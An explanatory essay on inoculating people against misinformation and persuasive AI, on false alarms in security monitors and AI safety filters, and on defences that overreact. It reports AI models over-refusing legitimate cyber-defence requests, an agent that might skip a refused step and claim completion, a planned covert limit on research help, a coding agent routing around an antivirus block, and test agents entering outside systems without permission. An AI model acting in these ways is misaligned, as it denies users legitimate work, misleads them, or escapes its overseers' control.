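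The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 as an explicit analogy with vaccination (*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, 2026). An inoculation starts by warning people that someone will try to change their minds. It then gives them a weak version of the argument with a refutation, or asks them to work out the refutation themselves. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) summarises the classical theory, in which the warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves, and the weak argument shows them what to expect and how to answer it. A vaccine doesn't need the warning, because lymphocytes respond whether or not the patient feels threatened.

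### From single claims to techniques

Early inoculations usually dealt with one argument at a time. That approach is poorly suited to AI, which can produce new arguments faster than anyone can refute them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have therefore tried to inoculate people against the techniques that many misleading messages share, such as scapegoating. This is closer to innate immunity, whose sensors respond to features common to many microbes. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which political claims are true. But honest people use some of the same techniques, especially emotional language, so a broad inoculation could make people suspicious of harmless messages.

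The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. The player runs a fake-news operation and gains followers by discrediting opponents, stirring up emotions, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports an early controlled trial with 196 people, in which players became better at spotting these techniques in 18 fake headlines than people who had played an unrelated game.

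*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) then tested five 90-second videos, each about one technique. In six laboratory trials, 6,464 Americans watched either an inoculation video or one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The table shows how much better the inoculated group told the two kinds apart, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores).

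| Technique | Recognising it | Judging what to trust | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False choices between two options | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
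| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average effect size is 0.53 for recognition and 0.20 for sharing. If scores follow a normal distribution, the typical viewer did better than about 70% of the control group at recognising a technique and better than about 58% at choosing what to share. The videos evidently improved people's ability to recognise the techniques much more than their intentions about what to share.

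The team also ran two of the videos as YouTube ads. About 5.4 million people saw them start, and 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some viewers one headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. Across 22,632 answers from viewers and a control group, the effect size (Cohen's h, which compares proportions) was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. That is at most four or five more correct answers per hundred people, or roughly a dollar for each additional correct answer at five cents a view.

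Every headline in the YouTube test contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had become more inclined to see manipulation everywhere, or who picked the technique named in the advertisement, would also have scored better. The laboratory trials are stronger evidence on this point because they included neutral posts.

### How quickly the protection fades

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how long inoculation lasts. In the first, participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among participants who weren't inoculated, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who read an inoculation message just before the petition. Other groups saw the petition about 8 or 29 days after the message,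 and some of them read the message a second time as a booster. The second experiment followed the same plan with *Bad News*.

| Inoculation | Effect at once (d) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |

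The climate message lost more than half its effect in a month, and the game had no detectable effect after nine days, but the videos could still work after a month. A booster for the message looks useful, but the difference between one dose and two was not statistically significant.

The booster clearly improved people's memory of the message but not their motivation to resist. Across the experiments, how much people remembered best predicted how long the protection lasted. This weakens the comparison with a vaccine, since immune memory can last a lifetime without any effort by the patient. People forget a psychological inoculation, like a school lesson, unless somebody repeats it. If one video a month were enough, and each viewing still cost five cents, reaching 250 million adults would cost about $150 million a year. A government or a large platform could afford that, although many people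 would skip the advertisements.

### Better judgement or more distrust?

The main objection to inoculation is that it may make people doubt everything. Suppose someone sees 100 true headlines and 100 fake ones. Before playing an inoculation game, she believes 80 of the true ones and 40 of the fake ones. Afterwards, she believes 65 of the true ones and 24 of the fake ones. A study that measures only belief in the fake headlines will report a success, even though she now doubts 35 true headlines instead of 20.

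Signal detection theory separates the two changes. It assumes that each headline seems more or less credible to the reader, and that she believes those above some threshold. True headlines seem more credible on average, but the two groups overlap. An intervention can help her tell them apart, which moves the groups further from each other, or it can merely raise her threshold. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between them is:

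d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of fake headlines believed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Before the game, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. Afterwards it is 0.39 − (−0.71), or about 1.10 with these rounded numbers. She has become more distrustful but has not become better at telling true from fake.

| Reader | True headlines believed | Fake headlines believed | Difference | d′ |
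|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 95% | 71% | 24 points | 1.1 |
| Before the game | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.1 |
| After it, if only distrust grows | 65% | 24% | 41 points | 1.1 |
| After it, if judgement improves | 80% | 24% | 56 points | 1.5 |

The first two rows illustrate a problem that Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and his colleagues have raised. The difference between the two shares isn't a safe measure of judgement either, because it can grow from 24 to 40 points when only the threshold has moved.

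In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this reasoning to five published studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. They used a version of the method that considers every possible threshold on the rating scale and doesn't require normal distributions. Players' ability to tell true from fake improved by d = 0.17, compared with 0.09 in the control groups, but the difference was not significant. Players' tendency to rate everything as fake grew by 0.57, compared with 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

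Such a shift could easily do more harm than good. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that rejecting sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines is probably worse than believing that phone masts cause the disease. Most people also see much more true news than fake news. If 50 of every 1,000 headlines are fake, the reader in the example now believes eight fewer fake headlines but doubts about 143 more true ones.

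Independent evidence supports part of the objection. In Graham, Skov and colleagues' *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), four teams of psychology students each repeated the 2020 trial with more true tweets. All four confirmed that the game lowered belief in false tweets, but it lowered belief in true ones by about the same amount.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with a larger analysis using the same theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal and notes that the earlier reanalysis covered only eight experiments with the games.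 Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked on the new analysis, also helped to develop the videos. The result may still be right, but a team with no stake in the question should repeat it.

An earlier study of about 1,000 participants in India found that *Bad News* clearly improved judgement. But everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, the critics (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and switched the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination (d = 0.04) or in general distrust (d = 0.10). The trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but could have missed a much smaller one.

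The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The critics' reanalysis covered only games, and the case for the videos is stronger because the video trials compared manipulative posts with similar neutral ones. *Bad News* probably improves judgement only slightly, if at all, and general distrust appears in many but not all trials. Some designs may work better than the game alone. Seabrooke and colleagues list a trial with 2,558 people in which players who also practised with feedback improved slightly (d = 0.06), while those who only played did not.

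People also recognise a technique more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they are scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a more realistic setting and found only limited benefits. But McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts in a simulated feed more than labelling posts as false did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell truth from falsehood only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

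### How persuasive AI has become

Conversations with AI may now be a greater threat than headlines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

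| Persuader | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. After roughly eight more hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about four points. AI was also better at raising money for charity. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

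AI seems to persuade better than people mainly because it supplies more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when the other side was making things up, since their suspicion of it had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims.

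This is a serious problem for inoculation against manipulation techniques. The models in the policy experiments had instructions to persuade by providing information, so they could persuade without scapegoating, personal attacks or outrage. Someone who has learned to spot those techniques may find nothing suspicious in 37 calm claims, several of them false.

AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The participants were paid to hold long conversations with strangers, which would be hard for a campaign to arrange. But a campaign could contact people shortly before a vote, and many people already talk to chatbots every week.

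### Warning people about chatbots

Orchinik and Rand (2026) write in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that little research has tested ways to protect people during such conversations. They tested a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI model that tried to change their views.

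The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling them which side the AI would argue for added no detectable benefit. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which is encouraging after the dispute over *Bad News*. If the warning also halved the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, AI would become about as persuasive as a professional canvasser.

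However, the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and the experiments measured people's views only immediately after the conversation. They tested a warning alone, without the weakened arguments or the practice in refuting them, so they are evidence for one part of inoculation. They also did not test an AI that tried to inform people fairly. A warning that halves the influence of a misleading chatbot might also halve the influence of an accurate one, such as those that researchers have used to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this problem. That research would need to include honest conversations as well as manipulative ones, the same kind of comparison that Higham's group demanded for headlines.

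A warning also has to reach people before the persuader does. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and someone running a covert campaign wouldn't either. Labeling a message as AI-written may not be enough, since earlier research they cite found that such labels didn't make messages less persuasive. The warning may work because it describes a motive as well as a source.

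*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes letting people experience AI's failures for themselves. It argues that experiencing manipulation protects people better than learning about it, and cites research including the YouTube campaign. But that campaign compared people who watched a video with people who didn't, so it can't show that experience works better than instruction. In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, the effect of the game, which offers the most direct experience, faded faster than the effect of a written message. *AI Watchdog* notes that most evidence on inoculation comes from static material, whereas a chatbot may mix helpful and manipulative replies in one conversation.

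### Can inoculated people protect others?

Vaccination can protect people who haven't been vaccinated, because an infection dies out when each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Something similar could happen with a misleading post. Suppose each person who shares it leads R others to share it, and that inoculating a fraction c of the population reduces sharing among those people by a fraction e. If people mix at random, the new figure is:

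R × (1 − c × e)

With R = 1.5, inoculating half the population would stop the spread only if it cut their sharing by more than two thirds. The laboratory trials found modest changes in what people said they would share, and the YouTube test didn't measure sharing. None of the trials described here measured whether uninoculated people benefited, so herd protection remains theoretical.

Even if inoculating some people helped protect others from manipulative posts, it would do little to protect those others from chatbots that persuade people one at a time. A campaign can start a new conversation with each person, so it doesn't rely on people passing its message on. Inoculation would protect only those who had received it and still remembered it from such chatbots.

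## How often would such a system attack the innocent?

People who become too suspicious of headlines reject some true ones. An automated monitor that is too suspicious can similarly flag innocent people, and the results are worse if it can block a payment or close an account.

In autoimmunity, the immune system mistakenly attacks the body it protects. *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history and parasite epidemiology* (Downie, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) applies signal detection theory to the immune system. Because signals from parasites overlap with those from the body's own molecules, lowering the threshold for a response increases the share of infections the body detects (sensitivity) but reduces the share of harmless things it leaves alone (specificity). The paper cites research that supports this trade-off by showing that greater reactivity to foreign antigens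 goes with greater reactivity to the body's own.

### Ten attacks in a million actions

Even small error rates can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose people and AI agents take a million actions a day on a network, and ten of these are malicious. A monitor catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches about ten attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that any one alarm is real is:

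P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

People tend to expect a figure near 99% because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied base-rate reasoning to a small office network that produces a million log records a day, assuming two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records. Even if a monitor caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would rise only to 42%, because it depends far more on the false-alarm rate.

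Dealing with 10,000 alarms a day at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeats the old security advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker with AI agents could go further and set off thousands of false alarms before the real attack.

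### Adding a second signal

The defender could respond only when a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the action. If the two monitors' errors are independent, false alarms fall from 10,000 to 100 a day, and the pair still catches 9.8 of the ten attacks on average. About one alarm in 11 is then real. A third independent monitor would reduce false alarms to one a day.

It is hard to make the monitors' errors independent because a harmless action that one monitor wrongly flags usually resembles an attack. A security engineer who asks how a virus hides itself will look suspicious to any model that reads the request. If the second monitor also flags 30% of the first one's false alarms, 3,000 a day remain.

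A better second signal comes from a different source, such as a missing payment or a call to the account holder. The defender can also wait for further signs, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes, although waiting gives a real attack more time. LISYS waited for ten matches, which helped keep its false alarms below two a day in its main test.

### Why most alarms may have to be false

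A well-set detector can still produce a high share of false alarms. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that evolution favours defences that often respond when there is no danger, because an unnecessary response usually does much less harm than a missed danger. If a response does harm C and completely prevents a harm H, it is worth making whenever the probability of danger is greater than C/H.

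In Nesse's example, running from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary. If a response does 1 unit of harm and prevents 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, and 999 out of 1,000 alarms at that level are false. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he couldn't believe his calculations at first.

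The principle also shows when a second signal is worth having. The table applies it to the million actions above, assuming that the monitors are independent and each response costs 1. Net benefit is the harm prevented in a day minus the total cost of the responses.

| Harm from one attack | Respond to one monitor | Respond only if two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −110 | 9,691 |
| 100,000 | 979,990 | 979,990 |
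| 1,000,000 | 9,889,990 | 9,800,890 |

For ordinary fraud, the defender should wait for confirmation. If an attack does more than 100,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary response, the few extra attacks that the second monitor misses do more harm than the 9,900 responses it avoids. So a defence against catastrophes may reasonably act on weak evidence if its response does little harm. If the response prevents only half the harm, the probability of an attack needed to justify it doubles.

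Evolution hasn't produced a single balance between the two errors. In the model that Downie and colleagues use, the best threshold is the one that makes a population grow fastest. Animals that face more infection should generally be more sensitive and less specific. The timing of the risk matters too. Among animals that have most of their offspring late in life, the best strategy is highly specific if infection is common before maturity and rare afterwards, but much more sensitive if that pattern is reversed. These are predictions from a model, and comparisons between real species have been inconclusive.

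A threshold can also become outdated. *Evolutionary psychiatry* suggests that human defences such as anxiety, which evolved in more dangerous surroundings, now cause much unnecessary suffering. Similarly, a society that lowers its thresholds during a wave of attacks would have to remember to raise them afterwards.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

Nesse's calculation assumes that whoever sets the threshold is also harmed by the mistakes. This is roughly true of a body, which suffers from both infection and autoimmunity. But an AI company can set a threshold while its customers bear the harm from false alarms. If the company bears all the harm from a missed attack but only 1% of the harm from an unnecessary response, it will respond when the probability of an attack is 100 times lower than the threshold that is best overall.

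But a company would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, so it might err the other way and tolerate too many misses. The more common error will therefore vary with the threat, and a regulator can't assume that companies are always too strict or always too lax.

The principle also fails if false alarms make people stop responding. If a monitor catches 99% of attacks but its operators have learned to ignore nine alarms out of ten, they will respond to only about 10% of attacks. Making the monitor more sensitive could then reduce protection, as happens when a smoke detector goes off so often that the household removes its battery.

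### When safety training blocks defenders

People who defend computers are especially likely to set off false alarms, because they study the same tools that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so any refusal was a false alarm.

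The students' requests went to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't help" and counted the refusals.

| Requests | Share the models refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| Making a system more secure | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
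| Analysing logs | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| With both suspicious words and authorisation | 50.0% |

Students who explained that they had permission, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team", were refused more often than those who didn't. To check whether the explanation was responsible, Campbell and colleagues had a model remove it from the requests, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The rewriting sometimes changed other words too, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

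Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as suspicious because attackers often make them falsely. That could be reasonable, since an attacker can easily type a false claim of permission, and the claim should raise suspicion if attackers make it more often than defenders do. The study included no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether they do, or how much misuse the refusals would have prevented.

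The rates are probably too high. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. The program found refusals in only 12.2% of the full set, so those 200 replies evidently weren't typical and don't provide a simple correction. The comparison of vocabulary is also imperfect, because students who used words like "exploit" were often asking for different things from those who didn't. Newer models may behave differently.

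Refused requests tended to resemble one another. Of the requests closest in meaning to a refused request, 33% were also refused, compared with 12% of those closest to other requests. False alarms therefore repeatedly affect the same kinds of work. A student can reword a refused question, but an AI agent securing a system may skip the refused step and report that it has finished.

Better training can reduce false alarms with little loss of safety. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on explanations of why requests were harmful, leaving out stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help". On one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, a Llama model's answer rate rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. That small increase could matter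 for a model with dangerous abilities.

### False alarms on current systems

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms when it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar "safety margin" for computer security, in which an automated filter blocks requests that are probably harmless.

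This follows Nesse's reasoning, and a false alarm does fairly little harm when it only passes a question to a weaker model. But the margin was evidently wider than necessary. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology interventions. If the new filter catches as much misuse as the old one, at least that share of the earlier interventions was unnecessary. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a further change in September, with 60% fewer false alarms in computer security. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the head of one company said that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

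A low average rate of interruption can hide a high rate for some groups of users. Anthropic said Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the security magazine CSO. But when Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried routine defensive tasks, the system rerouted them. If one session in 20 belonged to a security worker or biologist, and the filter interrupted all of those sessions and no others, the average would still be only 5%.

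In an informal test on the site seconds0, Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small, and its anonymous author chose many of the subjects because they were likely to trigger the filter, so the overall rate of 36% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

AI agents can set off alarms too. *ИИ-помощники программистов заставляют срабатывать антивирусы. Они считают, что их атакуют* (CNews, 2026) describes a week of data from June 2026 that the security company Sophos examined, covering Windows computers that ran both its antivirus software and AI coding assistants. Attempts to reach stored passwords and other credentials made up 56% of the activity that Sophos blocked. In one case, the software stopped OpenAI's Codex from downloading a programming language using a Windows tool that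 attackers also use. Codex then tried another such tool, which made it look even more like an intruder.

The data come from one company and can't show how common such alarms are elsewhere. Some of the alarms may also not have been mistakes. An assistant that unlocks saved passwords may be doing its job, but its user may not have expected or wanted this. The same ambiguity would arise with the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's sensors, which would look for unusual behaviour by agents.

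### Proving innocence

Companies offer some people a way around these filters. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a scheme that gives selected security researchers more permissive models. An identity check can serve as a second signal because it uses evidence from outside the request. It is far better evidence than a typed claim of permission, although an attacker could steal an approved account.

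However, the innocent person has to do the work of getting an exemption. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes how Claude stopped while fixing a security flaw in his own product. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to show identification, give up any special arrangement that kept his data from being stored, and wait several working days, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry account, but a small company is likely to find such requirements harder to meet than a large one with its own security department.

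He also complains that criminals avoid these restrictions by using open models without safeguards, and Campbell and colleagues make the same point about attackers. The complaint is partly right, but open models trail the best ones, so restrictions can still keep criminals from the strongest tools for a while. Whether that delay justifies the burden on defenders depends on how many defenders the restrictions slow down.

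People can challenge a false alarm only if they know what caused it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access when its monitors flag an account, which may occasionally affect legitimate defensive work. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a customer complains that OpenAI's warning didn't identify the activity that triggered it. Outsiders can't verify that the warning was wrong, but the customer couldn't properly challenge it without that information.

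### Setting and publishing a rate

A defender can start with the alarms that people can handle and work out how accurate the monitor must be. In the example with a million actions, the monitor must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 100,000 for at least half its alarms to be real. This is 1,000 times stricter than the original 1%. If no detector can achieve this while still catching enough attacks, the defender needs a second signal or a response mild enough that false alarms are tolerable.

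A stricter limit on false alarms means missing more threats. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) present software that screens plans for editing genomes. They aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate in a classifier for dangerous genetic material, and the closest setting gave 1.1%. At that setting, the classifier caught 72% of the harmless stand-ins for toxins (95% confidence interval: 43% to 89%).

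Proving that false alarms are rare takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 1%. But all the plans came from three templates, and if only the templates count as independent, the limit rises to 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a defender would need about 300,000 independent cases with no false alarms.

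Once a monitor is in use, independent reviewers could examine a random sample of its alarms. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share that were false to within about five percentage points. Counting successful complaints would be cheaper, but it would leave out everyone who gave up or never knew about the alarm. A company can always reduce false alarms by catching fewer attacks, so reviewers would also have to stage attacks to measure how many the monitor misses.

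Published figures should give absolute rates, because an 85% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 3% or from 1% to 0.15%. They should count people as well as actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions at random, someone who takes 100 actions a month has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of work, fewer people will have false alarms, but those people will have them repeatedly. Separate false-alarm rates for occupations such as nursing and security would reveal this, as would figures on how long people wait to regain access.

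Outsiders can't check any of these numbers if the interventions are invisible. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help with some AI research without telling the user. It reversed this decision after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Willison quotes the company's promise to show users each switch to a weaker model and give developers a reason for each refusal.

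## When does the response do more harm than the threat?

A response can do more harm than the threat even when the detector is right. Suppose a thief uses an AI agent to steal $500 from a shop. The shop's security software spots the theft and shuts down all payments for a day, which costs the shop $20,000 in sales. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped, but blocking one account would have. In Nesse's terms, the response costs more than the harm it prevents, so it isn't worth making even if an attack is certain.

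Unlike a false alarm, which is a mistake about the target, an overreaction is a response that is too large or lasts too long. An immune response can start without good reason, grow too large or fail to stop. According to *Hyperinflammation and immunomodulation in influenza, SARS-CoV-2 and syncytial respiratory virus infection*, any of these failures can lead to a cytokine storm. Allergy is the clearest example of a response that starts needlessly, and chronic inflammation is the clearest example of one that fails to stop.

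### A harmless trigger

An allergy is an exaggerated immune response to something harmless, such as pollen or a food. Immune tolerance normally prevents such responses. *Oral and sublingual immunotherapy for food allergy* explains that the body learns to ignore food proteins, partly by deleting or disabling the T cells that react to them. In people with food allergies, this tolerance either never formed or broke down. Their B cells make IgE antibodies, which attach to mast cells. When these people eat the food again, the mast cells release histamine and other substances that cause the symptoms.

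Even an allergic reaction may have some use. *IgE-Mast cell mediated allergy* (Udoye and Manz, 2023) describes two studies in which allergic reactions led animals to avoid the substance that caused them. Some foods are harmful only in large amounts, so an unpleasant reaction to a small amount could prevent later damage.

The security company CrowdStrike caused something similar on 19 July 2024, when it sent its customers a file to help its software recognise an attack technique. The file contained 21 fields where the software expected 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have. When this happens in the core of Windows, Windows stops the whole computer to prevent worse damage. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed, though no attack was under way.

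CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. By comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record, caused about $10 billion in damage.

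The comparison with allergy is imperfect because CrowdStrike's software didn't mistake the file for an attack, but both cases lacked a check for tolerance. CrowdStrike's automated check was faulty, and the company sent the file to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The outage doesn't show that the software does more harm than good overall, since it also blocks real attacks.

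### A response that feeds itself

A cytokine storm can begin with a real infection. Cytokines activate immune cells and cause other cells to die, and the dying cells provoke the release of more cytokines. Normally, regulatory T cells restrain the response, and macrophages release substances that calm it. *The "cytokine storm" in infection and sepsis* attributes the storm to the failure of this negative feedback. Cytokine production then becomes disproportionate to its trigger and no longer helps to clear the infection, as *The many faces of cytokine storm syndrome* describes.

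China's stock market had a comparable problem in January 2016. Regulators had introduced a rule meant to calm panics. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

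Once the index had fallen by almost 5%, investors had a reason to sell before the halt trapped them. After trading resumed, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so they had even more reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model how a halt can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the limit.

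Prices might have fallen anyway, because investors were worried about China's currency and economy. They rose by about 2% on the day after the suspension, then fell by about 5% on the following Monday. The US experience suggests that the spacing of the limits matters. American exchanges halt trading when prices fall by 7% and again at 13%, a much wider gap than in China. The first limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and prices didn't reach the second on any of them. A defence that escalates in steps should therefore space them far enough apart that people's reaction to one doesn't set off the next.

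### A response that doesn't stop

Once the microbes are gone, the body has to actively end inflammation by stopping more neutrophils from arriving, clearing dead cells and switching macrophages to repair. *Failed resolution as a mechanistic basis of difficult-to-treat rheumatoid arthritis* explains that this process can fail after the original trigger has passed, leaving chronic inflammation.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting records of who called whom for a large share of Americans' phone calls. From 2006, the legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had set to expire at the end of 2005 but repeatedly extended. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

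In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, reported that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the mass collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system. A later study by the board found that the new system had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The agency shut it down in 2019.

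The comparison with a healed wound isn't exact, because terrorism hadn't disappeared. Officials can almost always point to some remaining danger, so a better test is whether the measure still reduces that danger. On the board's evidence, this measure hardly reduced it.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have also halted some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, then reviewed each run before letting it restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

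After its models entered outside systems without permission during tests, Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

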